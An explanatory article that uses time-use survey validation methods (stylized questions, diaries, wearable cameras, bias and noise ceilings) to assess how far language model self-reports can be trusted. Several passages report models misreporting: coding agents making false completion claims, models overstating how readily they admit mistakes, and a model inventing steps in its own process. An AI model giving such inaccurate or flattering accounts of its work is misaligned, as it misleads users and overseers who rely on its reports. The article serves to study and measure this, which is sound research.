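# Lessons from time-use survey validation for checking language model self-reports

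## Self-reports by people and by language models

Time-use research measures how people divide their days among paid work, housework, travel, leisure and sleep. Most of its data are people's own reports, and for decades survey researchers have compared those reports with diaries, official records, cameras and motion sensors to find out how far to trust them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also produce self-reports when users and developers ask what they tend to do, what they did on a task and why. A model's self-report is any statement it makes about its own tendencies, past actions, reasoning or internal state. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) uses the term in nearly the same sense. To check a self-report from a person or a model, a researcher needs a second record to compare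 it with.

### A day of housework, measured three ways

The cheapest way to learn how much housework someone does is to ask a *stylized question*, which asks for a usual or typical amount. The British Household Panel Survey included one every year from 1992. Kan and Pudney (2007), in *Measurement Error in Stylised and Diary Data on Time Use*, give the wording: "About how many hours do you spend on housework in an average week", with cooking, cleaning and laundry as examples. Suppose a respondent named Daniel answers 14, or two hours a day. The question he answered is also *directive*, meaning that it reveals which behavior the researcher is interested in.

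A *time diary* is a chronological record of everything a person did over a day or a week, from which the researcher later adds up the time spent on housework. Kan and Pudney's respondents kept diaries for seven days. For each quarter-hour, they chose a main activity from a list of 35 and, if they wished, a secondary one. Daniel's diary for Tuesday shows 15 minutes of making breakfast, 45 of cooking dinner and 15 of washing up. He also folded laundry for half an hour in front of the television. That makes 75 minutes of housework, or 105 if the laundry counts.

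For the third measurement, Daniel wears a camera. *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study* (Harms, Gershuny and colleagues, 2019) used cameras with 131 adults in and around Oxford. Each camera took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds. An activity had to fill three successive images, about a minute, to count as an episode, and a shorter one was coded as part of whatever came before it. The same person coded the diaries and the images, but about four months apart and with no way to match them. On Daniel's Tuesday, the camera would show him reading messages while the pasta boiled, which shortens the cooking time, and wiping down the kitchen at lunchtime, which he never wrote down. Suppose the camera's total is 83 minutes.

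So one man can have four different figures (120, 105, 75 and 83 minutes) without lying. The 120-minute figure refers to an average week, and this Tuesday may have been lighter than usual.

### Bias, random error and reliability

Suppose Daniel and four other invented people each wear the camera and keep a diary for an ordinary week, and answer the stylized question twice, a month apart.

| Hours of housework per week | Camera | Question | Question, a month later | Diary |
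|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 8 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| Daniel | 11 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Eva | 13 | 16 | 15 | 9 |
| Farid | 19 | 22 | 22 | 19 |
| Mean | 11 | 14 | 14 | 11 |

A researcher who treats the camera as closer to the truth than the reports is using it as a *criterion measure*. Against that criterion, every first answer to the question is three hours too high. This is *bias*, error that runs in one direction on average, so adding five thousand similar respondents would leave the mean at 14. The diary errors of +3, −3, +4, −4 and 0 are *random error*, which scatters around the true value. They cancel out, so the diary mean is correct, but they change the ranking. Ben falls below Ana, and the correlation between diary and camera is about 0.81, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship. The question ranks all five people correctly despite its bias. Which instrument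 is better therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to know how much housework people do or who does more of it.

*Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements agree with each other, whether or not they are right. The two rounds of answers to the question correlate at 0.99, but both are wrong by three hours on average. Real data are less tidy than the table. Kan and Pudney find bias in the stylized answers and substantial random error in both instruments.

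Most time-use studies have not used cameras, so researchers have had to rely on a *convergent comparison*, which compares two fallible measures of the same thing without assuming that either is true. If the survey question gives three hours more than the diary, researchers can't tell which is wrong without making a further assumption. Kan and Pudney assume that the diary is right on average.

Criterion measures also have faults. In the Oxford study, hair and clothing sometimes covered the lens, and people took the camera off to bathe. The researchers filled the gaps by going through the pictures with the participants, so even this criterion depended slightly on self-report. When a criterion is unreliable, a perfect report cannot correlate with it more strongly than the square root of its reliability. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*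 (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with human ratings of their behavior. The ratings had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, so the highest observable correlation was between 0.55 and 0.78, and a correlation of 0.5 would have been a strong result.

### How a person arrives at an answer

The usual account of how people answer survey questions goes back to the survey methodologist Roger Tourangeau, who set it out in 1984 in one of the *Background Papers* by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues. A respondent has to understand the question, recall the relevant facts, make a judgment from them and select a response, and can go wrong at each step. Tourangeau's example is a question about whether the respondent has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. One respondent might take "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the last. Another might remember two similar visits as one. A third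 might recall the visit but misjudge how long ago it was, and a fourth might leave it out from embarrassment. He did not claim that everyone follows the steps in order; some people pick an answer before the interviewer has finished reading the question.

A misunderstood category can distort the results of an entire survey. *Measuring Time Use in Development Settings* (Seymour, Malapit and Quisumbing, 2017) describes a time diary with a category for "farming", meant to cover all work with crops and livestock. The survey team in Bangladesh took the word to mean work away from the homestead. They recorded the hours women spent on animals and vegetable gardens at home as domestic work, so the survey badly understated women's farming.

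Earlier questions can also change how people interpret a later one. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, report an experiment on the Monetary Control Bill, which few respondents had heard of. After unrelated questions, 12.5 percent favored it. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5 percent did, apparently because they took it for an anti-inflation measure. Tourangeau and Rasinski treat recall as a kind of sampling that overrepresents whatever comes to mind most easily. They add that people edit the result, checking it against their earlier answers and against what sounds respectable. An answer can therefore vary from one occasion to the next although nothing in the person's memory has changed.

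All four steps affect Daniel's figure of 14 hours. He must decide whether shopping counts as housework, recall some recent weeks, average them and choose a number he is willing to report. Kan and Pudney single out the recall and the averaging as difficult. They also suspect that such a general question lets people answer from their existing self-image. Later work has added motives to the scheme. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, acknowledges that the scheme left them out and recommends supplementing it with research on satisficing (giving the first answer that will do) and on the interview as a conversation.

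The scheme describes human memory, and a language model may not go through the same steps, but it is still a useful list of where errors could enter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes failures that resemble errors at the first and last steps. Models give contradictory explanations when the wording of a question changes, and they may offer the explanation a user would like to hear. People and models differ most in the middle steps, especially recall.

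### Four kinds of model self-report

Developers have logs of what their models do, but they also want the models' own reports. Logs cover only what has already happened and are often too long to read. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that behavioral tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a model may meet in use. Software developers who give a job to a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own, tend to rely on its closing summary and spot checks, according to the interviews and user studies that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) review in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. Sometimes another agent continues the work in a fresh session and depends on written records of what came before. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that false claims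 can be passed on this way. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, now include a measure of "false completion claims". Barez and colleagues consider self-reports useful for suggesting hypotheses and deciding what to examine first, but insufficient for establishing that a model has no hidden objective.

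**A general claim about tendencies** is the counterpart of the stylized question. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how 14 models handle everyday tasks, asked each model 23 multiple-choice questions of this type, such as "How does the assistant respond when the requested constraints cannot all be satisfied?" Blandfort and Pawar ask for a rate, such as how often the model would abandon a correct answer in some exam subject when the user pushes back. Like Daniel's average week, such an answer summarizes many occasions, none of which can be inspected when answering. But Daniel was present on those occasions and can remember some of them, which the model cannot do.

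A model's account of one finished task resembles a diary that someone fills in at the end of the day. The counterpart to the camera is the *execution log*, an automatic record of the model's actions, such as commands run and files changed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that the software around the agent writes this log during the work, and that the agent writes none of it.

A time-use diary has to account for the whole day. In the version that Seymour and colleagues describe, the interviewer draws lines across a grid of 96 quarter-hours and can see at once if any are missing. An agent's closing message has no grid, so every sentence in it can be true even if it omits most of the work. It also makes claims about whether the work succeeded, which diaries seldom do. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent changed the setup of a database and assured the user that the missing tables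 would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent only then found that its new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to carry out, because each began with a comment. A log of actions would have confirmed that the agent made the edit, but somebody had to check the result to find that the claim about its effect was false.

Some after-the-fact accounts describe a process that left no log. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. The description included the claim that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. They attributed this claim to imitation of the many human authors in its training data.

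**A chain of thought** is the text a model writes while working on a task, before its final answer. The nearest human equivalent is a diary kept throughout the day, or a person thinking aloud. A diary entry about cooking is separate from the cooking, but a model produces each word from the words before it, so its chain of thought can be part of how it does the task. This changes the usual worry about *reactivity*, which occurs when measuring a behavior or state changes it. Keeping a diary may prompt someone to mop the floor, and a researcher can hope to keep that effect small. A chain of thought overlaps with the activity it records, so removing it may change the result. Even so, the text may omit some of what influenced the answer. It may also be hard to obtain. Only 11.5 percent of the 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed contained any such passages, and their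 median length was 40 characters, which suggests they were summaries rather than the original reasoning.

A rating of an internal state, such as how positive the model's tone is on a scale from 1 to 10, corresponds to the column in the European time diary where people rate how much they enjoyed each activity. Harms and colleagues left that column out when they coded the images. A photograph of a full sink, for example, would not have shown how much the person enjoyed the activity. Models are easier to check than diarists in this one respect, because researchers can compare the rating with a *probe*, a simple readout computed from the model's internal activity that estimates the state.

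A matching rating may still not be introspective. Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective only if it is accurate and the internal state helped cause it. They test this with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. When the temperature was low, Gemini 1.0 correctly judged from the style of its recent answers that it was "relatively low". When the temperature was high, the model denied having one. They accept the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection. The case is weak because the causal path ran through text that anyone else could have read, much as Daniel might infer from a page of terse diary entries that he had been in a bad mood.

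### No memory of other conversations

When Daniel says 14 hours, he can in principle go back over last week's dinners and count, but a deployed model usually can't do the equivalent. Each conversation starts from the same weights, the numbers fixed in training, and the model has no access to what it wrote to other users. Users may have pushed back on its answers a million times, but if someone asks how often it gives in, it can't recall those conversations and has to base its general claim on something else.

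People do not always count episodes either. According to Effortmark's *Book review*, *The Psychology of Survey Response*, Tourangeau's later book with Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, lists generic memories alongside specific ones, as well as the filling in of missing details. Someone who answers "I cook most evenings, so call it 14" is using a generic memory. A model's general claim looks like that sort of answer, except that the model cannot check it against particular episodes. Daniel's generic memory, however, came at least partly from his own cooking. A model's training shaped its behavior but also contained a great deal of writing about AI assistants in general, so a plausible claim could reflect either the model's own behavior or that writing. Two controls help to separate these sources. A *generic-agent question* is the same question asked about capable AI agents in general instead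 of about the model answering. A *cross-matching test* checks whether a report fits the reporter's own record better than it fits other reporters' records.

Developers can give a model the record of its past behavior that it lacks. In one condition, Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured behavior in other situations before asking for a prediction. A coding agent can also read the notes from an earlier session. In both cases, the model is reading about its past, and an outsider with the same file could read the same information.

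Because a model carries no memory from one run to the next, a researcher can also ask it the same question thousands of times without earlier answers affecting later ones, which no survey of people can do. A person who hears a question twice may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which makes the question look more reliable than it is. *AgentHabit* asked each model every question ten times and shuffled the options each time, so that a habit of picking the first option would not be mistaken for a self-description. Researchers can also sample a model's behavior repeatedly. Blandfort and Pawar did this for each situation and obtained a rate, which is impossible for Daniel's Tuesday because he lives through it only once.

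Averaging over *n* independent runs shrinks random error in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a hundred runs cut it to a tenth, but averaging does not reduce bias. Because every run uses the same weights, a thousand answers can agree closely and all be wrong by the same amount, like the two rounds of answers in the table. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend resampling and rewording to test whether a self-report is stable, and ask for independent evidence, such as experiments that alter the model's internal activity, before anyone believes it. Reruns also do not add respondents. If 14 models give ten answers each, the sample for any conclusion about models in general is still 14, not 140.

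## General estimates compared with diaries and sampled behavior

When people answer a stylized question and also keep a diary, the two totals usually differ, but not always in the same direction. Americans tend to report more housework in their answers than in diaries, but they report much less sleep. These are convergent comparisons, so a gap may also arise because the two instruments measure slightly different things.

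### Housework

Most early studies took general estimates from one survey and diaries from another, so a difference between the groups of people surveyed could be mistaken for a difference between the methods. *Measuring Housework Participation* (Kan, 2006) avoided this problem by using the Home On-line Study, a British survey in which the same 632 men and 666 women provided both. According to *Contrasting Stylized Questions of Sleep with Diary Measures* (Kaplan, Kopp and Phipps, 2016), the published version of Kan's analysis found that estimates of weekly housework exceeded the diaries by about 0.79 hours for women and 1.96 hours for men. Earlier American, Australian and Finnish studies also found higher figures in the estimates than in the diaries, although in some of them the gap was larger among women.

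Lee and Waite (2005), in *Husbands' and wives' time spent on housework*, found a much wider gap with a different method, experience sampling. A beeper goes off at random moments and respondents note what they are doing, so they have almost nothing to remember. The wives in the American sample estimated that they did 26 hours of housework a week, but the beeper records came to 15.

Danish data show the opposite pattern. Bonke (2005), in *Paid Work and Unpaid Work*, compared answers and diaries from the Danish Time Use Survey of 2001. According to Kan, both men and women reported less housework in their answers than in their diaries, and the gap in hours was larger for women. In Norway, Kitterød and Lyngstad (2005), in *Diary versus questionnaire information on time spent on housework*, found only modest differences, which varied with age but not with sex. Kan suggests that Scandinavians feel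 less pressure to claim a lot of housework. But the Danish question also named nine tasks, including shopping, gardening, repairs and collecting children, while many surveys mention only a few routine chores.

### Exercise, sleep and paid work

*CAPTURE24* (Gershuny, Harms and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the Oxford camera project, compared questionnaire and diary reports of exercise in the UK Time Use Survey of 2014–15. Respondents said how often they had exercised in the past four weeks and kept diaries on randomly chosen days. If people swim on 14 of 28 days, about half of their diaries should contain a swim. Among respondents who reported more than three sessions a week, the diaries showed walking, cycling, running or swimming on only 13 to 22 percent of days, depending on the activity. Across all reported frequencies, the questionnaire rates were about double the diary rates. Some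 of this gap may not be exaggeration, because the diary uses ten-minute slots and misses some activities shorter than five minutes. A short walk could therefore count in the questionnaire but not in the diary, though this is a poor explanation for the gap in swimming.

Sleep shows the opposite gap, with general estimates lower than diary figures. In the American Time Use Survey, an interviewer takes each respondent through the previous day by telephone, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. Adults averaged 8.7 hours of sleep in the 2014 diaries. Two national health surveys that asked for average sleep in a 24-hour period got 7.1 hours in the same year. Kaplan and colleagues put the usual difference between the two methods at roughly 1.7 hours.

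In an American estimate for paid work, stylized answers run 3.52 hours a week above the diaries. The gap varies from person to person. Juster, Ono and Stafford found that the two measures agree closely for people who work regularly, according to Kan. John Robinson found larger gaps among people with long hours and irregular patterns.

In Denmark, questionnaire answers and diaries differed by less than an hour a week on average, but Bonke (2002), in *Paid work and unpaid work*, shows large differences in both directions. People who reported 50 hours or more recorded about 13 fewer in their diaries. Those who reported between 1 and 19 hours recorded about 12 more, although there were only 30 of them. Another 1,093 people reported zero hours but recorded an average of seven and a half, perhaps because the interview skipped the job questions for anyone who described themselves as not employed.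 Without this group, the answers exceeded the diaries by about four hours a week, which is close to the American figure.

Random error would produce part of this pattern even if nobody were biased, because grouping people by their answers also groups them partly by their errors. People who happen to overestimate are more likely to be in the 50-hour group, and people who happen to underestimate are more likely to be in the groups that report the fewest hours.

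### Proposed causes

To give a general, or "stylized", estimate, a respondent has to recall and average ordinary days and adjust for weekends and holidays. The estimates for different activities also don't have to add up to a week. Kan notes that a person's stylized estimates for all activities tend to total more than 168 hours, which cannot happen in a diary of main activities.

Kaplan and colleagues examined the arithmetic directly in cognitive interviews, in which a researcher asks people how they arrived at their answers. Of 29 participants, nine gave a usual figure for the past week's sleep, typically about seven hours. Four others added up the nights and divided, and another four started from a usual figure and adjusted it. These eight reported only about 5.5 hours. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that these participants adjusted too far, but the group is very small, and those who had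 slept badly may have had more reason to calculate.

**Irregular schedules.** People find it harder to average their days when the days differ. Besides Robinson's result, Kan cites British data in which the error in reported working hours grew with the variation between days. In her own data, irregular housework hours were associated with a larger gap among women. Kaplan and colleagues also had participants wear a Fitbit, a wristband that infers sleep from lack of movement, for a week. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the stylized answers scored 0.62 against the device on weekdays but only 0.30 on weekends, when people keep less regular hours. Part of this difference would arise anyway, because a week has five weekday nights to average and only two weekend nights.

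Many respondents who are asked for an average give a familiar number without trying to work it out. In an online experiment with 1,233 people, Kaplan and colleagues found that stylized sleep answers bunched at whole numbers such as six and seven and became rare above eight. Diaries also involve estimation. In 104 recorded interviews from the American survey, respondents explained 83 of their sleep and wake times, and none of the explanations was direct recall. They mostly cited an alarm clock or what was on television. The diary's advantage is that each estimate covers one event on one known day.

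**Misdating events.** The British exercise question covers four weeks, so respondents have to judge which sessions fell within them. Someone who last swam five weeks ago may remember the swim as more recent and count it, much as Tourangeau's respondent misjudged the date of a doctor's visit. Misdating raises the total if people wrongly include more sessions than they wrongly leave out. It could have inflated the exercise rates, but only a dated record of every session would show by how much. It is a poor explanation for the sleep gap, because people sleep every night and misplacing one night hardly changes the average. A question about an average week also has no fixed start or end to misjudge.

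General estimates can differ from diaries and sampled behavior because they count different activities or days. Housework has no agreed definition. Kan notes that respondents may include childcare, gardening or repairs that the researcher codes elsewhere, and may count the same hour twice when they cook and do laundry at the same time. In Lee and Waite's study, including secondary activities raised the beeper estimate for wives from 15 hours to 21.2, closing more than half of the gap with their general estimate. For paid work, Bonke explains that a randomly chosen diary day may fall on a holiday or a sick day, while a question about normal hours leaves such days out. The diary may also separate out private calls and breaks that the worker counts as work.

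### What people mean by sleep

The American sleep study examined definitions most closely. About half of the interviewed participants took "sleep" to mean being fully unconscious, and the rest also included dozing or trying to fall asleep. In their diaries, the first group averaged 7.25 hours and the second 8.18. The two groups' answers about the past week differed by a similar amount, but those about an average weekday differed by only a quarter of an hour. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that people may answer the most general question with a standard figure, whatever they mean by sleep.

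Such differences are between people. For two reports by the same person to differ, the diary and the question have to encourage different definitions, as they do in the American survey. Its sleep total includes naps and sleeplessness, and if someone falls asleep within 30 minutes of going to bed, the whole period counts as sleep. Interviewers also used potentially leading wording 69 percent of the time when they asked about waking, most often "What time did you get up?" A respondent who lay awake for half an hour before getting up would then report that half hour as sleep.

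In the online experiment, some participants read a definition of sleep that included naps but excluded resting with closed eyes. The gap between diary and stylized answers was about 47 minutes without the definition and 32 with it. Differing definitions therefore account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

The Fitbit helps to divide up the rest. The 35 participants who wore it as instructed reported 7.26 hours of sleep in the diary and 6.56 in answer to the question about the past week, a gap of 42 minutes. The device recorded 7.11 hours for the diary day and 6.88 for the average night of the week. So the diary was nine minutes above the device's figure for that day, and the answer was 19 minutes below its average for the week. The remaining 14 minutes came from people sleeping longer on the diary day than on their average night, which is not an error in either report. This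 division is rough because the sample is small and the device can mistake watching television for sleep and a restless sleeper for someone awake.

In both studies, the same people answered both instruments, and the gap was about 40 minutes, far less than the 1.7 hours between the national surveys. Much of the national gap probably comes from how the surveys are run, including what they code as sleep, whether they round to whole hours, and how they treat weekends.

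### Model questionnaires compared with sampled behavior

For a model, researchers can replace the diary with a sample of its behavior. In *AgentHabit*, each model carried out 86 open-ended tasks three times with a simulated user. Another language model then labeled every run on 23 behavioral axes, such as how the agent deals with missing information. In a check on 17 runs, its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators 83.5 percent of the time. Fourteen of the models also answered the questionnaire. On average, a model's most common answer matched its most common behavior on 50.9 percent of the axes, compared with 33.3 percent expected from random answers. The rate ranged from 34.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

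A stricter test compares the distribution of answers with the distribution of behavior. On a scale where 1 means the two are identical, the models scored 0.48, worse than the 0.58 that uniform random answers would score. This is weaker evidence against the self-reports than it seems, because a model asked what it typically does can sensibly pick the same option every time, even if it behaves that way in only 60 percent of runs. Random answers can score higher because they are spread across the options, as the behavior is.

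The errors on particular axes are more informative. The table lists some of the most common answers, pooled over the 14 models, with the average frequency of the same behavior in the runs where it could occur.

| Reported behavior | Share of answers (%) | Observed frequency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Admits its own mistake when revising work | 96.4 | 22.9 |
| Asks the user questions both before and after its first answer | 91.4 | 15.9 |
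| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100.0 | 42.8 |
| Applies the user's requirements inconsistently | 67.9 | 27.4 |
| Does not search the web | 77.9 | 47.7 |
| Uses the user's own circumstances to shape the answer | 100.0 | 95.9 |

The models overstated how readily they admit mistakes, even though the instructions asked for typical rather than ideal behavior. They also overstated their inconsistency and understated their web searches. The direction of error varied by activity, as it does when people estimate their time use.

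*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* instead tested whether models that claim more of a trait also show more of it. Each model rated 240 statements about its behavior 30 times, and the answers grouped into five traits. To sample behavior, the study collected five responses from each model to each of 20 ordinary prompts. Across the traits, the average correlation between self-report and human ratings of behavior was 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

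Self-reported verbosity correlated with words per response at only 0.12, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.47. With 25 models, the data are consistent with anything from a weak negative relationship to a moderate positive one. Words are easy to count, but the verbosity scale has more to do with disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers of help than with length. The correlation with human ratings of verbosity was 0.40, though its interval also included zero. Self-reports of guardedness, or how cautious a model is, correlated with human ratings at −0.14. This result is harder to explain away, because human raters were more consistent about guardedness than about any other trait.

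This design cannot detect a bias that all the models share. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, compared levels instead. They wrote 3,200 scenarios, each with two sensible courses of action, covering 20 behavioral patterns such as organization and financial risk-taking. They compared how often a model chose one of the two actions with its questionnaire score for the same pattern. The gap averaged 22.7 percentage points and was at least 40 points in a fifth of the comparisons. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for rash behavior under negative emotion, where questionnaire scores were often higher than the models' choices implied.

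These points measure error less directly than hours do. The comparison treats middling agreement with "I act rashly when upset" as equivalent to acting rashly half the time when upset, but the two are different. The models also came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, which are much older than the models in *AgentHabit*.

### Which human causes apply to models

The models had no memory of past runs, so these gaps cannot come from misdating runs, averaging them incorrectly, or estimating instead of counting. Averaging could become a problem if a developer gave a model a log of past runs and asked for a summary, but none of the three studies did this.

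Irregular behavior might still make self-reports less accurate, because one answer cannot describe a habit that changes from task to task. In the table above, the most constant behavior, using the user's circumstances, is also the one the models reported most accurately. However, anyone would expect this of a good assistant, so a stock answer would also have been right. A proper test would follow Robinson's work on paid hours and check whether reports become less accurate as behavior becomes more variable.

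Differing ideas of what counts as a behavior can also affect model self-reports, as the verbosity scale shows. They are a weaker explanation for the errors in *AgentHabit*, because the researchers wrote the answer options from the same definitions that the judge applied, and the models still missed about half of the axes. The study had no comparison group that saw vaguer options, so it cannot show how much the definitions helped.

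The best-supported explanation is ambiguity about which situation a question refers to. Respondents asked about their normal working hours have to decide which weeks are normal, and a question about a model's habits doesn't specify the kind of task. Liu and colleagues tested their models in four settings: choosing for themselves, giving everyday advice, advising on a task and carrying one out. For the same model and behavioral pattern, the highest and lowest rates across these settings differed by 23.4 points on average. Two halves of the scenarios within a setting gave very similar profiles, so the differences between settings were not just noise.

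That variation cannot account for the whole gap. Suppose every questionnaire score perfectly described one of the four settings. Liu and colleagues compared the scores with the average over all four, and a single setting can differ from that average by at most three-quarters of the range. The gap would then be at most 17.6 points on average, but they found 22.7. The difference in scales may explain some of the rest.

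The 25-model study contains another sign that the imagined situation matters. The models responded to general statements and also answered multiple-choice questions about concrete scenarios that targeted the same tendencies. The models' rankings in the two formats were essentially unrelated (average correlation −0.07), although the change of format may be partly responsible. The *AgentHabit* questionnaire referred only to "diverse open-ended agent tasks", while the agents doing the tasks had a search tool. A model that pictured an ordinary chat without tools would naturally say that it does not search the web. Listing the available tools in the question would show whether this is why the models understated their searching.

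## Separating bias from random error

When a person's general ("stylized") estimate and diary disagree, the gap alone does not show how much of it is bias and how much is chance. Kan and Pudney separated the two using 1,422 general estimates, each paired with a seven-day diary from the same person. The respondents were married and cohabiting people in the Home On-line Survey.

### Two equations for one person's housework

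Let H be a person's true average weekly hours of housework, which nobody observes. The researcher has a diary total, D, and a stylized answer, S:

D = H + U

S = H + bias + V

U and V are random errors that average zero. The method rests on three assumptions:

- The diary is right on average, although it may be wrong for any one person.
- The stylized answer differs from the truth by a bias, which can vary with characteristics such as sex and employment, plus random error.
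- The random errors in the two measures are unrelated. People whose answers are too high are no more likely than others to have diaries that are too high.

Among people with the same characteristics, both errors must also be unrelated to true housework.

Since the random errors U and V average zero, the average bias is the mean of S − D over many people. U and V are harder to separate because the spread of S − D reflects both, and more data on the difference alone would not show which is larger.

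Kan and Pudney therefore analyzed the two measures separately. They predicted each one from sex, age, employment, education and household composition, and kept the residuals, the part of each figure that the prediction missed. Suppose Daniel does four hours more housework than a typical man in his circumstances. Those four hours are in both of his residuals, but U is only in the diary residual and V only in the stylized one. If ε stands for this real difference from similar people, then:

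Variance of diary residuals = Var(ε) + Var(U)

Variance of stylized residuals = Var(ε) + Var(V)

Covariance of the two residuals = Var(ε)

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here only ε can make them do so, because their errors are unrelated. Subtracting the covariance from each quantity's variance therefore leaves the variance of its random error.

| | Stylized answer | Diary |
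|---|---|---|
| Variance of residuals | 71.00 | 39.45 |
| Covariance | 18.44 | 18.44 |
| Variance of random error | 52.56 | about 21 |

These figures are in squared hours. Their square roots are the standard deviations of the random error, 7.2 hours a week for the stylized answer and 4.6 for the diary. Real differences between similar people have a standard deviation of 4.3 hours, so random error varies more than these differences do in both instruments. The average bias in the stylized answer, 1.33 hours, is small by comparison.

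Some of the diary's error comes from the particular week it covers rather than from misreporting. H refers to an average week, so someone who spent the diary week in bed with flu would record too little housework even if every entry were correct. Collecting several diary weeks per person would reduce this part of the error.

### A bias that depends on the definition

The figure of 1.33 hours comes from diaries in which only main activities count as housework. When Kan and Pudney added secondary activities, like Daniel's laundry, the average bias fell to 0.30 hours. Much of the apparent exaggeration therefore came from how housework was defined. The variance of the random error in the stylized answer barely changed, going from 52.56 to 50.63.

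The small average is partly luck, however, because men and women err in opposite directions.

| Average weekly hours | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Stylized answer | 6.72 | 16.41 |
| Diary, main activities only | 4.66 | 15.90 |
| Diary, main and secondary activities | 5.02 | 17.46 |

On the broader definition, men's answers are 1.7 hours above their diaries and women's are about one hour below. The broader definition explains only a small part of the men's excess, and it turns the women's small excess into a shortfall. The bias has little effect on the average for all couples, but it distorts estimates of how couples share the work.

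### Weakened correlations and noise ceilings

Random error cancels out of an average, but it makes people look more different from one another than they are. The extra differences have nothing to do with anything else a researcher might measure, so correlations shrink. If errors in repeated measurements are unrelated, a measure's reliability equals the share of its variance that is not random error, and

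observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Kan and Pudney's figures show how much random error can weaken a correlation. Among people with similar characteristics, the reliability of the stylized answer is 18.44/71.00, or 0.26, and that of the diary is 18.44/39.45, or 0.47. Both instruments measure the same housework, so the true correlation is 1, but the residuals correlate at only √(0.26 × 0.47), or about 0.35. The same errors matter less in the whole sample, because men and women differ by more than ten hours a week. In that sample, random error makes up about half the variance in the stylized answers and a quarter in the diaries.

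Setting the true correlation to 1 gives the *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation that a perfect report could reach. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which compared neural networks' scores for images with people's ratings, sets out the usual steps. The researcher splits the ratings into random halves, correlates the two sets of averages and adjusts the result upward, because each average uses only half the ratings. The adjusted correlation is the reliability of the ratings. The ceiling is the square root of this reliability or, if the other measure is noisy too, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

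Dividing an observed correlation by its ceiling estimates the correlation that noise-free measures would have shown. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* applied this correction to the correlations between self-report and human ratings for its five traits. Four of the corrected correlations still lay between −0.18 and 0.26. The correlation for verbosity rose from 0.40 to 0.71, but the correction adds no data, so this result is no more certain than before.

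Nearly all of this noise was in the human ratings. The models' self-report scores from the first 15 runs correlated with those from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher on every trait, so inconsistent answers cannot explain why the self-reports predicted so little.

When researchers sample behavior instead of rating it, the noise comes from the limited number of samples. Blandfort and Pawar used simulations to estimate how well a perfect predictor would do against each set of measured rates, and dropped cases in which behavior was too noisy or too constant to rank. Even when models saw the exact test questions, the median correlation between predicted and actual behavior was 27 percent of what a perfect predictor would achieve, so sampling noise did not explain most of the shortfall.

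### Correcting a large survey with a smaller one

The British Household Panel Survey is much larger than the Home On-line Survey and has far better data on people's circumstances, but it has no diaries. Both surveys include the same housework question, so Kan and Pudney used what they had learned from the smaller survey to correct the larger survey's data.

How much the errors matter depends on the analysis. If housework is the outcome, random error only makes the results less precise, but a bias that varies between groups can still make them misleading. In the Home On-line Survey, each additional child under 16 was associated with about 3.5 more hours of housework a week for women according to their stylized answers, and 1.6 according to their diaries. If housework is instead used to predict something else, random error pulls its coefficient toward zero. In the simplest case, this coefficient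 is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor, and random error in the predictor increases that variance without changing the covariance.

The correction has two steps. In the small survey, the researcher regresses S − D on people's characteristics to predict the bias for each kind of person. The researcher also calculates the variance of V as above. In the large survey, the researcher subtracts the predicted bias from each answer, then calculates the slope with a modified regression that first removes the known error variance.

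Kan and Pudney applied this correction to data from 6,515 people who had rated their satisfaction with their leisure time from 1 to 7. Before correction, each weekly hour of housework lowered the predicted rating by 0.009 points. After correction, the drop was 0.019 points, or 0.020 with secondary activities included, so ten extra hours a week would lower the rating by about a fifth of a point instead of a tenth. The coefficients for satisfaction with life and with one's spouse also at least doubled, but neither was statistically significant after correction. The published standard errors are somewhat too small because they were calculated as if the bias and error variance were known.

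Correcting group averages is simpler because only the bias matters. With secondary activities included, the men's average in the large survey falls from 5.8 hours to 4.2, and the women's rises from 17.3 to 18.1. The gap grows from 11.5 hours to 13.9.

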